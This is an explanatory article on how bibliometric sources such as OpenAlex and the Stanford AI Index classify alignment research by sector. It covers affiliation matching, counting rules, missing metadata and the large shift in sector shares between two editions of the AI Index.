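# How publication statistics classify alignment research by nonprofits, governments and independent researchers

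## From an author's affiliation to a sector share

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Universities, AI companies, nonprofit organisations, government bodies and people with no employer in the field all publish it. Statistics on AI research usually sort papers into broad sectors, such as academia, industry, government and nonprofit, using affiliations, the organisations that authors name on their papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, attributes 68.1% of all AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry. Sector shares are harder to work out for alignment research, because much of it comes from organisations that are neither universities nor companies, and much of it never appears in a journal or at a conference.

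Large funders of alignment research need some idea of who already does the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, offered funding of up to £1 million through *The Alignment Project*. Concern about corporate influence is another reason to measure each sector's share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares academic and corporate output from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for authorship, it finds 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability, compared with 3,140 and 1,272 for generative AI as a whole. Companies therefore have about 37% of the safety papers but 29% of the total. The comparison covers only these two sectors, so it has no category for a paper written entirely at a nonprofit.

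People also base recommendations on such counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, finds that most of the recent growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. It recommends improving the work of researchers already interested in safety, rather than only adding papers and people. This recommendation depends on knowing which researchers work outside those organisations.

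### What counts as alignment, and who does it

Definitions of alignment research differ on whether it includes control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and lists control as a separate term. AISI's fund treats control as part of alignment research. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project qualifies if it helps to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, or if it helps to stop systems that do attempt them.

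Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three senses of the word "alignment". A system may count as aligned when it reliably does the tasks people give it, when its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, or when it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. A company's routine work on reducing a chatbot's false statements is alignment research in the first sense but may not be in the third, and some researchers would even object to it for making systems more capable. Sector shares will probably differ between these two senses because they include different papers. Many counts avoid the problem by measuring AI safety, a wider category. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists "alignment training" as one of 17 subdomains, with 457 of 2,328 safety papers.

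Four groups cause most of the trouble for sector statistics:

- Nonprofit labs are research organisations outside universities and government that do not seek profit, such as the Center for AI Safety.
- Safety institutes are government bodies that test or study advanced AI, such as AISI.
- Training programmes are fellowships that pair new researchers with mentors, such as MATS.
- Independent researchers list no employing organisation. A typical case is an author who prints only "Independent" under their name.

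None of these is marginal to the field. The Singapore contributors include people from the Center for AI Safety, AISI and MATS, as well as Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collects safety papers partly by organisation, and its list includes the Center for AI Safety, AISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI alongside Anthropic and Meta. The paper by Jha and colleagues is another example. It appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and its three authors list the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Arb Research and AFFINE as their affiliations. Few readers could assign all three organisations to a sector from their names alone.

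### The five steps

A piece of work goes through five steps before it contributes to a percentage in a chart.

1. A database indexes the work. A forum post or web report outside the places that the database harvests never enters the count.
2. The database records each author's affiliation. If the source supplies no affiliation text, the author has no organisation.
3. Software matches the affiliation to a known organisation. It may find none, or the wrong one.
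4. The organisation has an institution type, such as company or nonprofit, and the type determines the sector. An ill-fitting type misplaces every paper from that organisation.
5. Someone counts the paper under a rule. The rule may leave out authors whose organisation is unknown, or give a sector more credit than its authors' part in the work would suggest.

OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, authors and institutions, supplies the AI Index with its publication data and documents most of this process in public. According to its *Getting indexed*, OpenAlex includes a work only if it already appears in a source that OpenAlex harvests. These sources are PubMed, Crossref and DataCite (which register permanent identifiers for publications), and thousands of repositories, including arXiv, where researchers post papers without journal or conference review. A report that exists only on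 a nonprofit's website is therefore generally excluded. Counts of conference papers are narrower. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 accepted papers and leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which it describes as a large part of safety work.

Databases can fail to record affiliations on a very large scale. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In OpenAlex's September 2025 data, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had institution data, against 61% of those published in 2025. In a newer release of the database, the figures were 84% and 54%. According to Jahn, this is probably partly because some large publishers do not pass affiliations on to Crossref, and partly because OpenAlex had technical faults. These percentages describe commercial journals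 and cannot be applied to alignment research, much of which appears elsewhere, but there too a database cannot classify an author whose affiliation it never received.

The matching step causes the most problems for small organisations. OpenAlex links affiliation text to entries in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research organisations with identifiers and types. It has used a new matcher since 28 September 2026. OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* reports that this matcher identifies exactly the right institutions for 89% of a random sample of affiliation texts, up from 73% for the previous version. The remaining errors most often involve organisations with no ROR record.

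Matching errors vary by sector. In July 2026, before the new matcher, OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reported that for most academic institutions more than 98% of the affiliation links were correct and the software found more than 90% of the links it should have. Errors were more acute for companies and small research institutes, which have few publications for the software to learn from and often have short names made of common words. For example, OpenAlex wrongly linked the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center, which has no ROR record, to a company called Optical Sciences, which has one. This makes university work look like company work. A small alignment nonprofit with a short name and no ROR record faces a similar risk.

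Authors without an organisation can even be matched to an unrelated one. *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council)* (Jeppsson, March 2026) reported that OpenAlex had matched the placeholder "Independent - affiliation not provided to SSRN" to Oldham Council, a British local authority. (SSRN is a site for preprints.) OpenAlex had also matched some self-described independent consultants and researchers to the council. The council had around 400,000 links between works and authors, nearly all of them wrong. An unresolved affiliation, one that is missing or that the database could not match, at least leaves a visible gap. In its advice on correcting matches, OpenAlex's *AI curation guide* also treats a wrong match as worse than no match.

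Assigning a type to each institution involves less guesswork because OpenAlex takes a single type from ROR, as OpenAlex's *Institution types* explains. However, one type may not describe an organisation properly.

### One paper under different counting rules

Even if every earlier step goes as well as it can, the counting rule still has a large effect, as an invented paper with four authors shows. The first author, who led the work, is a fellow on a training programme. The second and third work at the same university, and the fourth works at a company. The fellow gave the programme as their affiliation, but the database has no record of the programme, so that affiliation is unresolved.

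| Counting rule | Academia | Industry | Training programme | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 0 | ignored |
| Fractional counting by author | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Fractional counting by author, unresolved part dropped | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | dropped |
| Fractional counting by organisation, unresolved part dropped | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | dropped |
| First-author counting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
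| Primary attribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whole counting gives one full count to every sector or organisation that appears on a paper. A paper with two academic authors and one industry author counts once for academia and once for industry. Stanford HAI treats countries the same way, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records a frequent criticism of this method, which is that the counts add up to more than the number of papers. From the first example, an analyst can report that academia and industry each appear on 100% of the papers, or can divide by the number of counts and report 50% each. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell which kind a chart shows unless it names its denominator.

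Under fractional counting, the weights for each paper sum to one. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish several versions. Counting by author gives each of the four people a quarter, so academia gets 1/2 and industry 1/4, with 1/4 unresolved. (An author with two affiliations splits that quarter between them.) Counting by organisation gives each organisation the same weight however many authors it has. Waltman and van Eck prefer counting by author, or a similar method by address, and their example is persuasive. If nine of ten authors work at one organisation and the tenth at another, counting by organisation gives each organisation half the paper, while counting by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which is a better guess at their unknown real contributions.

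Many analysts drop the unresolved quarter and rescale the rest, which turns 1/2 and 1/4 into 2/3 and 1/3. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) does this in a study of conference papers by country. Each of a paper's k different affiliations gets a weight of 1/k, and the reported shares cover only the affiliations that resolve to a country. The study also reports how much it could not resolve, which is good practice. Rescaling preserves the two-to-one ratio between academia and industry, so it assigns the missing quarter in that same ratio, 1/6 of the paper to academia and 1/12 to industry, even though the fellow works in neither. Over a whole field, this does no harm if the unresolved authors resemble the resolved ones. In alignment research there is good reason to think they do not, because the organisations most likely to lack a record are the small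 and new ones outside universities.

Arguably, whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution. Whole counting shows how many alignment papers have at least one company author. It is a poor measure of how much of the research companies do, particularly where company researchers often join projects that other people lead. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) documents other methods, and two further rules are meant to identify who led the work.

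First-author counting assigns the paper to the first author's organisation. For the invented paper that organisation is unresolved, so a chart that leaves out unresolved affiliations omits the whole paper, even though three of its authors have usable affiliation records. Primary attribution gives the whole paper to the organisation that an analyst judges to have led it, which here is the training programme. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses this rule. Its software searches each paper's front matter and acknowledgments for names on a prepared list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and a language model then checks the matches and picks the leading organisation. A company qualifies only if its own authors lead the paper, whereas a fellowship qualifies even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgments. Google DeepMind, for example, appears on 107 of the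 safety papers but is the primary organisation on only 42. Primary attribution depends on judgement and on the list, and a programme missing from the list gets no credit.

This assumes that the fellow named the programme. Many fellows are also graduate students, and *What holds AI safety together*, a study of co-authorship across 200 safety papers, acknowledges in its discussion that fellows might list their universities instead. Fractional counting by author would then give academia 3/4 of the invented paper and industry 1/4, with no unresolved share to signal a problem. If the fellow had written "Independent" and the software had repeated its earlier mistake, it would have assigned a quarter of the paper to Oldham Council.

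## OpenAlex: one type for every institution

OpenAlex wrongly placed independent consultants at Oldham Council when it matched their affiliation text to an institution. The match also gave them the council's sector, because OpenAlex has no other information about an author's sector.

### From affiliation text to a type

OpenAlex stores each affiliation as it appears in the source and calls this text a raw affiliation string. According to OpenAlex, publications have used almost 200,000 different strings for the University of British Columbia alone, including departments, translations and misspellings such as "University of Brtish Columbia". By July 2026, OpenAlex had linked more than 150 million distinct strings to over 130,000 institutions.

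The matcher that OpenAlex introduced in September 2026 finds about 18 candidate institutions for each affiliation string. A small model scores them, and the software then chooses none, one or several, using ROR's information about which organisations belong to which. OpenAlex notes that a string can match no institution but still yield a country, if the address names one. The author then appears in national statistics but has no sector.

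Statistics from before that date, including those in the *AI Index Report 2026*, depend on an older method. Its main component was a deep-learning model that OpenAlex last trained in April 2023, so the model alone could not recognise organisations that joined ROR later. A monthly set of rules filled some gaps, as did a matcher from ROR and Crossref that OpenAlex added around January 2025. NISO's *Crossref, ROR, Develop Strategy for Affiliation Matching* (2025) quotes ROR's report that the matcher created affiliations for 7,700 institutions. OpenAlex reports that, on a benchmark, the combined method found about 92% of the correct institutions, and about 93% of the institutions it named were correct. The results were probably worse for new organisations, and alignment research has many of them.

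Once a string has an institution, the type follows automatically. Every institution has exactly one of eight types, which OpenAlex derives from ROR.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Education | Universities, colleges and medical schools, such as Harvard |
| Healthcare | Hospitals and medical centres, but not medical schools |
| Company | For-profit companies involved in research, such as Google |
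| Archive | Museums, libraries and zoos that look after research and heritage materials |
| Nonprofit | Non-governmental organisations that do or fund research, such as the Max Planck Society |
| Government | Government agencies that do or fund research, such as CNRS in France |
| Facility | Specialised sites such as national laboratories, telescopes and particle accelerators |
| Other | Organisations outside ROR's standard categories, such as university presses |

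OpenAlex has no "academia" type, so an analyst has to decide which types to include in an academic share. Counting only the education type excludes the Max Planck Society and CNRS, two of Europe's largest producers of basic research. The nonprofit type is a poor guide to nonprofit labs because it puts a ten-person alignment lab in the same category as the Max Planck Society, which will dominate any total.

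OpenAlex assigns types to institutions, so an independent researcher has no type, and neither does anyone whose affiliation OpenAlex could not match. Its count of works for each type is also a whole count, because it includes every work with at least one institution of that type.

ROR also records parent and child organisations. OpenAlex copies this hierarchy into a field called lineage, which lists an institution and every organisation above it, so users can count either a single lab or the whole university. OpenAlex's *Institutions* explains that some very large umbrella organisations, including certain multinational companies, have a flag that excludes them from some analyses.

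Lineage can change a paper's sector, since parent and child institutions can have different types. Suppose a university hosts an alignment centre that has its own ROR record, which lists it as a nonprofit. If the authors name only the centre, their paper counts as nonprofit work under the centre's type and as academic work under the university's. If the centre had no record, the affiliation string could match only the university, and only if the authors had mentioned it.

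The hierarchy is open to dispute. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) describes a biodiversity centre that ROR lists as "related" to a university rather than as its child. The centre's papers could count towards the university in Scopus, a commercial database, while OpenAlex kept them separate. The paper also describes a physics cluster with two parents, the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Dresden, so a paper that named only Dresden and the cluster could count towards Würzburg.

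### Organisations with no ROR record

OpenAlex began with institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft had discontinued, and some of these had no ROR record. Justin Barrett, who built OpenAlex's earlier matchers, told ROR in an interview that OpenAlex dropped them because about 97% of its institution assignments already pointed to organisations in ROR, and many of the remaining entries were duplicates or had no location. He described a lot of the remaining entries as "just garbage".

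This was a reasonable decision for a database of all science. But the loss, up to 3% across all fields, could be much larger in a small field with many new organisations. Barrett thought OpenAlex might later add institutions of its own, but according to its current guidance, it still creates them only from ROR.

If an organisation has no record in OpenAlex, the software may match the affiliation on its paper to nothing, or to an unrelated organisation with a similar name. If the affiliation also names a larger body, such as a host university, the paper may count only for that body. OpenAlex keeps the original text and lets users search it, so an analyst who knows an unlisted organisation's name can still find its papers, but a chart of the eight types will not include them under the right heading.

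An organisation can request a ROR record for free. It can also ask ROR to change an existing record, for example by adding alternative names. These are worth adding because OpenAlex warns that matching will keep failing on new papers if authors print a translated name that ROR does not list. OpenAlex also takes an institution's type from ROR, so requests to correct the type should presumably go there.

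Correcting a bad match is harder for a small organisation. OpenAlex used to direct users to the works-magnet, a correction tool run by the French research ministry, but has closed that route. Now only paying members can use the replacement tool, and they can correct only their own institution's matches. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) lists the Member tier at $5,000 a year, which a five-person nonprofit is much less likely to pay than a university library. Everyone else has to contact support. OpenAlex says it cannot afford to moderate requests from every user.

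Each correction changes how OpenAlex treats an exact string on every work that carries it, so one edit can fix or damage the records of thousands of papers. Many apparent matching errors occur because a work is on the wrong author's profile, even though the string is right. In OpenAlex's support data, this accounts for about four in five complaints about a wrong institution on an author's profile.

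### Missing affiliations

Neither a ROR record nor a better matcher helps if OpenAlex has no affiliation text. The most widely cited estimate is that over 60% of journal articles in OpenAlex lack some or all of their institutions. Borrego and Urbano (2025) repeat this figure in *OpenAlex*, their review of the database. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* that it comes from a snapshot of 10 October 2022.

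The figure is a poor estimate for recent AI papers because it includes articles with only some of their institutions missing, and because the problem was especially common in older publications and in the social sciences and humanities. The share of articles with complete information had also been rising over time. The same early study found that missing data left Chinese institutions particularly underrepresented.

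Checking the papers themselves gives a better idea of how OpenAlex treats a well-known university. In *Accuracy of affiliation information in open bibliographic data sources*, van Eck, van den Boomen and Visser compared OpenAlex with OpenAIRE, another open database, for Leiden University. They used publications from 2020 to 2023 that both databases indexed, and an OpenAlex snapshot from August 2024. At least one database attributed 42,215 of these publications to Leiden. Both did so for 72% of them, OpenAlex alone for 11% and OpenAIRE alone for 17%. They then drew 30 publications at random from each of the three groups and looked for Leiden on the landing pages and in the PDFs.

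All 60 sampled publications that OpenAlex attributed to Leiden named the university, so OpenAlex's estimated precision (the share of attributions that are correct) is 100%. Of the 30 sampled publications that only OpenAIRE attributed to Leiden, 19 named it. Scaled up, these results imply that OpenAlex found 88% of Leiden's publications and missed about 4,600. OpenAIRE also found 88%, with a precision of 93%.

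These estimates are probably a little generous. A sample of 60 could easily contain no errors even if the true rate were a few per cent, and the 88% ignores publications that both databases missed. OpenAlex lacked the Leiden affiliation text for 15 of the 19 omissions, and had the text but failed to make the link for the other four. Six of the 19 were preprints, mostly from arXiv, with no affiliation text. Alignment preprints will have the same problem, since it affects even an old university with a distinctive name.

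In November 2025 OpenAlex switched to Walden, a complete rewrite of its software, and users soon noticed that affiliations had disappeared. Jahn reported that December that coverage of 2025 articles had fallen to 54%, with large differences between publishers. Wiley's coverage was stable, but the new release had institution data for only 6.3% of 2025 articles from Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample. Before Walden, OpenAlex had affiliations for 94% of Elsevier's 2023 articles.

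Walden explains only part of this, since coverage was already falling in the September 2025 snapshot. Elsevier and Springer Nature are among the publishers that do not share affiliations through Crossref, whereas Wiley does. But for the same set of articles, the new release had institution data for about 1.28 million fewer than the old one, and Elsevier's losses extended across all years from 2018. Author names did not disappear in the same way. A publisher's policy towards Crossref cannot easily account for the missing institution data, so a technical fault in OpenAlex is likely.

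Crossref's *Insights from a roundtable on author affiliation metadata* reports that only one in three journal articles from 2023 and 2024 had affiliation data in Crossref. OpenAlex tries to fill in missing affiliations from PubMed and publishers' web pages. Lovakov and Sterligov cite an estimate that about 40% of 2025 journal articles outside PubMed depend on affiliations that OpenAlex collected from web pages. A change to a publisher's website or to the collecting software can therefore remove many affiliations at once.

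Coverage depends heavily on the type of publication:

- Biomedical articles do well. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) used about 2 million articles from PubMed Central, a free archive, and found no institution for only 2.8% of first authors.
- Chinese journals do worse. In *Beyond openness* (2025), 68% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex had affiliation text.
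- Papers with very large teams lose many links. The journals with the most missing links in Lovakov and Sterligov's comparison include several in particle physics and astrophysics.

Some machine learning papers are missing from OpenAlex altogether, a separate problem that better affiliation matching would not fix. For the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the field's main journals, Lovakov and Sterligov found 91 publications from 2020 to 2025 in OpenAlex and 2,022 in Scopus.

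### Wrong affiliations

In 2026 OpenAlex audited its data for errors that link researchers to organisations on security watch lists. These errors are particularly harmful because funders and governments often use publication data to check for such ties, and a false link can hold up a grant.

OpenAlex identified 192 organisations with ROR records on watch lists from Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It then screened all of the roughly 2.5 million affiliation strings linked to them. In 6,191 cases the software had merged an unrelated organisation into a listed one. For example, it had linked Engineering-Physics, Inc. to a Russian Institute of Engineering Physics. OpenAlex submitted corrections for all 6,191 cases.

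That is about 0.25% of the strings linked to the listed organisations, most of which were presumably linked correctly. The audit does not measure what share of the strings from a small company or nonprofit with no ROR record OpenAlex links to another organisation. It also covered only one type of error, and OpenAlex carried it out itself.

Precision varies a lot between institutions, even those with records. Borrego and Urbano cite a test on the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex found 93% of the school's publications, but 24% of the search results belonged to other institutions, giving a precision of 76%, compared with 100% for Leiden. One plausible reason is that French laboratories often have several parent organisations, which OpenAlex acknowledges is difficult to handle.

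Some errors start before the matching, when software takes text from the wrong part of a page. Borrego and Urbano show a record in which OpenAlex had combined the author's real affiliation with institutions from the funding section and with a South Korean pharmaceutical company that had no apparent connection to the work. In the same way, an alignment paper whose funding section names a charity could be given a nonprofit affiliation. Wrong affiliations also spread to author profiles. Borrego's profile listed eight incorrect past institutions and Urbano's listed eleven, so filling a gap from an author's earlier papers could introduce more errors.

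Page layout can cause the same problem across a whole platform. McCurley (2025), in *bad data quality for affiliations*, started a discussion on an OpenAlex forum after finding that the database listed McCurley as affiliated with the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, a country McCurley had never visited. Simon van Bellen replied with figures for Érudit, a Canadian platform with about 350 journals, mostly in the social sciences and humanities. The affiliations in OpenAlex were all correct for 61% of article-author pairs, partly correct for 13%, and all wrong or missing for 26%. Van Bellen blamed software that searched for footnotes on the first page, which on Érudit is a standard cover page.

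### Repairs, and the case for OpenAlex

OpenAlex has since repaired much of the damage. On 15 December 2025, Jahn rechecked a sample of 500 Elsevier articles that had lacked affiliations and found that a quarter had regained them. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAlex restored 23.9 million strings that were missing from an internal table, which brought back institution links for about 20 million works. It also applied about 165,000 corrections from the works-magnet. The new matcher followed in September.

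Lovakov and Sterligov's comparison is the best evidence on the database after these repairs, since they collected their data in October 2026. They used 200 German institutions and 639 leading journals for which OpenAlex and Scopus had nearly the same number of publications, so any remaining difference should come mostly from affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, but the two databases ranked the institutions almost identically (rank correlation 0.993).

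The collapse in recent years no longer appears in this sample. The gap was 8.2% for publications from 2024 and 6.6% for those from 2025. Over the whole period, Elsevier's gap was 9.2%, not far from Wiley's 6.9%. The largest gaps are now at smaller publishers, at about 26% for the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and 27% for Optica. For the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many computer science papers, OpenAlex had slightly more links than Scopus.

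Lovakov and Sterligov also examined 67 pairs of an institution and a journal with especially large differences. Among 4,645 links that appeared only in Scopus, 23% involved papers for which OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any author. In another 34%, the author's likely entry in OpenAlex did not include the institution. OpenAlex failed to assign an institution named in the author's text in only two cases. For large institutions with ROR records, missing or incorrect text is therefore now a much bigger problem than failed matching. We can infer little from this about alignment organisations, many of which are small and may have no ROR record. Lovakov and Sterligov also expect their results to be better than the average for all journals and organisations.

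Commercial databases make mistakes too. In one physics paper that Lovakov and Sterligov checked, OpenAlex had an author's affiliation right and Scopus had wrongly added a German laboratory. In the forum discussion, Euan Adie, who uses OpenAlex's affiliations heavily in a working product, reported comparing them with manually checked data and other databases. Adie said about 80% of articles had correct affiliations, broadly in line with the commercial databases, and most of the rest had missing rather than wrong data. Adie gave no sample sizes, so this is more an informed user's impression than a measurement.

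Adie also compared OpenAlex with some customers' own publication records. The totals agreed to within about 5 to 10% for all but one customer, an international collaboration whose authors sometimes named it as their main affiliation and sometimes named their home institution instead. The same problem arises for a training programme whose fellows are also university students, and the affiliation text alone is not enough to solve it.

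Another advantage of OpenAlex is that outsiders can see its mistakes by comparing the original string with the institution that the software chose. Van Eck and colleagues could not establish why OpenAIRE had wrongly attributed papers to Leiden, since OpenAIRE does not publish its strings. OpenAlex's openness makes a careful study of alignment papers possible, because a researcher can download the unmatched strings and classify them by hand, but it helps much less when someone only reads a chart of the eight types.

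Frequent repairs also mean that two analysts who use OpenAlex a few months apart may get different answers. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the September 2025 and February 2026 snapshots for works published from 2018 to 2024. Records from repositories rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while records from conference sources fell by 42%. Haupka advises researchers to state which snapshot they used. Much AI work appears at conferences and in repositories, so an AI trend that combines figures from before and after Walden could reflect changes in the database more than changes in research.

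COMET (2026) trained a small language model to extract affiliations from arXiv papers and released the results for all of arXiv up to December 2025. OpenAlex can use this data set to fill in affiliations missing from arXiv records. Papers from an alignment nonprofit with no ROR record would then gain a readable affiliation but still no institution type, because there would be no record to match the affiliation to.

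## The Stanford AI Index: two editions, two different pictures

Stanford HAI includes an author in the AI Index's sector chart only if OpenAlex has both an affiliation and an institution type for them. Between the two latest editions, the share of AI publications with no known country nearly doubled. Academia's share in the chart fell from 84.9% to 68.1%, while the nonprofit share rose from 1.7% to 4.6%. A change in the data, or in how Stanford HAI processed it, is a much more likely explanation than universities losing a sixth of the field in a year.

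### From OpenAlex records to five sectors

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* was the first edition to use OpenAlex, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* describes a nearly identical method. The team starts with English-language publications that OpenAlex labels as computer science, then runs the CSO Classifier on their titles and abstracts. This program uses a catalogue of about 15,000 computer science topics, of which 2,369 concern AI. It looks for direct mentions of topics in the catalogue, uses numerical representations of words to find related topics, then removes outliers and adds broader headings.

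Stanford HAI acknowledges that starting from computer science may exclude AI research from fields such as the social sciences. It would presumably also exclude an alignment paper that OpenAlex files under philosophy. Neither edition charts alignment as a main topic. The 2026 edition also counts "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, using keywords in four categories. The keywords include "safety", under security, and "interpretability", under transparency, but not "alignment". The sector chart covers AI research as a whole, with no separate version for alignment.

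Stanford HAI takes authors' affiliations from OpenAlex. A footnote on countries explains that these affiliations may come from the paper itself or from the author's most recent publications. If the same is true for sectors, a training fellow who lists no affiliation could be recorded under the university from their previous paper, and the Index would count their alignment work as academic.

The Index uses whole counting, so a paper can count for several sectors. According to the appendix, the Index lists a publication under "Unknown" when its authors' affiliations are missing, but the appendix does not cover publications with only some affiliations missing.

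Neither edition's appendix explains the last step, which converts OpenAlex's eight institution types into the AI Index's five sectors (academia, industry, government, nonprofit and other). Some pairings are obvious, such as company and industry. But hospitals could reasonably go under academia or "other", and national laboratories, which have the type "facility", could go under government. The 2025 edition's commentary on China refers to academia as "the education sector", which suggests that academia may include only the education type. If so, the academic share leaves out institutes such as the Max Planck Society.

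### Shares of papers or shares of counts

The 68.1% figure for academia is probably a share of all sector counts, not of all papers. Each sector's figure would therefore be lower than the share of papers with an author from that sector. The five published shares for 2024 add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and so do those for 2023. If a paper can count for several sectors, shares of all papers should add up to more than 100%.

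The topic figures in the two editions can't be compared directly. The 2025 edition reports machine learning's share of AI papers (75.7%), while the 2026 edition reports its share of topic labels (37%), and a paper can have several labels. The 2026 edition also charts about 195,900 machine learning papers out of 257,900 AI publications, or 76%, so machine learning's share of papers hardly changed.

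This particular switch cannot explain the fall in academia, because the sector shares add up to 100% in both editions.

### What changed between the editions

The latest year in the 2025 edition is 2023, and in the 2026 edition it is 2024.

| | 2025 edition (for 2023) | 2026 edition (for 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Industry | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| Government | 4.9% | 12.4% |
| Nonprofit | 1.7% | 4.6% |
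| Other | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Unknown country, as a share of all publications | 20.7% | 39.3% |

Every sector except academia gained, and the government and nonprofit shares both more than doubled. The commentary on the 2026 sector chart does not mention that the previous edition's figures were so different. A misprint is unlikely, because Stanford HAI corrected another publication figure after the chapter first appeared in April 2026 but left the sector shares unchanged. That correction lowered the share of AI publications in journals from 62.8% to 47%.

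The scale of the 2026 chart suggests that Stanford HAI revised the whole series. The chart runs from 2013 to 2024, and its axis is labeled in steps of ten up to 70%. In the 2025 edition, academia's share was 85.9% in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023. A line at that height would need at least one more label, and probably two. Academia's share therefore seems to be much lower in the new series for the earlier years too, in which case most of the drop from 84.9% to 68.1% did not happen between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts, so anyone measuring the trend should take all the years from one edition.

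The US figures also suggest a revision. The 2026 edition reports that the US share of publications fell by 3 percentage points, to 7.3%, which would put the 2023 share at a little over 10%, but the 2025 edition gave 9.2%. This evidence is weaker, since the "3" might be loose rounding.

The set of papers seems to have changed very little between the two editions. Both report about 102,000 AI publications in 2013. For 2023, the 2025 edition reports 242,740, and the 2026 edition's 2024 total and 6.3% growth rate imply about 242,600. If the papers are mostly the same, the revision must come from their affiliations, or from how Stanford HAI sorted and counted them.

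### The United States, Europe and China

Both editions also break down each of three large areas by sector. In the 2026 edition, the US shares are 50.9% for academia and 24.5% for industry. Government and nonprofits have theயremaining 13.1% and 11.6%, but the order is not clear from the written commentary. US nonprofits therefore have at least 11.6%, more than twice their worldwide share. The 2025 edition has the same ambiguity, but the two values are 4.0% and 3.9%, so the US nonprofit share roughly tripled between editions in either case.

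Real changes in who does research are rarely that fast, and the figures for academia are even harder to believe:

- In the United States, academia's share fell from 75.6% to 50.9%.
- In Europe, it fell from 79.5% to 55.3%.
- In China, it fell from 84.5% to 54.7%. Government's share there is now 25.1%, and it was at most 7.0% in the previous edition.

The academic shares for the United States, Europe and China are now all well below the worldwide share of 68.1%, so the share in other countries must be far above it. A rough calculation weights each area by its share of publications and leaves out the "other" sector, which the charts for individual areas omit. It implies that India and the rest of the world would have to be about 94% academic in 2024, compared with about 93% in 2023. The combined share for the United States, Europe and China would have fallen from 81% to 54%.

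Almost the entire fall would then have happened in these three areas, with none in a group that includes Japan, South Korea and Canada. That would be strange if research were really shifting away from universities. It could also mean that the two charts count papers slightly differently, since Stanford HAI does not explain how it assigns sectors within a country when a paper has authors in several countries.

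### How far the unknown publications could move the shares

The sector chart shows only known affiliations, but it is possible to work out how much the unknown ones could matter. Let *s* be a sector's published share, *u* the unknown share of all publications, and *q* the sector's share among the unknown publications. The sector's true share is then

*s* × (1 − *u*) + *q* × *u*

Nobody knows *q*, but it must lie between 0 and 1, and these limits give the lowest and highest possible shares. For academia in 2024, the lowest is 0.681 × 0.607, or 41%. Adding the unknown 39% gives the highest, 81%.

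Neither edition publishes an unknown share for sectors, so the calculation has to use the unknown share for countries instead. It also treats the published figures as shares of papers, although they are probably shares of counts.

| Sector | Possible range for 2023 | Possible range for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 67–88% | 41–81% |
| Industry | 6–26% | 7–46% |
| Government | 4–25% | 8–47% |
| Nonprofit | 1–22% | 3–42% |
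| Other | 1–22% | 2–41% |

Academia's two ranges overlap between 67% and 81%, so the published fall is compatible with no real change. For example, academia's true share could have been 75% in both years if 37% of the unknown publications were academic in 2023 and 86% were in 2024. That is a big difference, but not an absurd one if the additional unknown publications in 2024 were mostly university papers whose affiliations were missing.

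A more common assumption is that unknown publications resemble known ones. If so, academia's true share was 84.9% in 2023 and at most 81% in 2024, a fall of about 4 points or more. But this still assumes that Stanford HAI sorted institutions the same way for both editions, which the evidence above gives good reason to doubt.

The upper limit for nonprofits is unrealistic because it would require every unknown publication to come from a nonprofit. Under the more moderate assumption that nonprofits were twice as common among the unknown publications as among the known ones, their true share in 2024 would be about 6.5% rather than 4.6%. The wide range still shows that the published 4.6% depends heavily on an assumption nobody has checked.

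### Are the unknown publications different?

In the 2025 edition, publications with an unknown country made up 20.7% of the total but received only 7.5% of citations. On average, they had about a third as many citations as the rest. This is evidence against treating them as a random sample, though it doesn't show which sectors they came from. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) also asks OpenAlex to improve affiliation data, particularly for countries and institutions "that have traditionally been less visible", and new alignment organisations are not very visible either.

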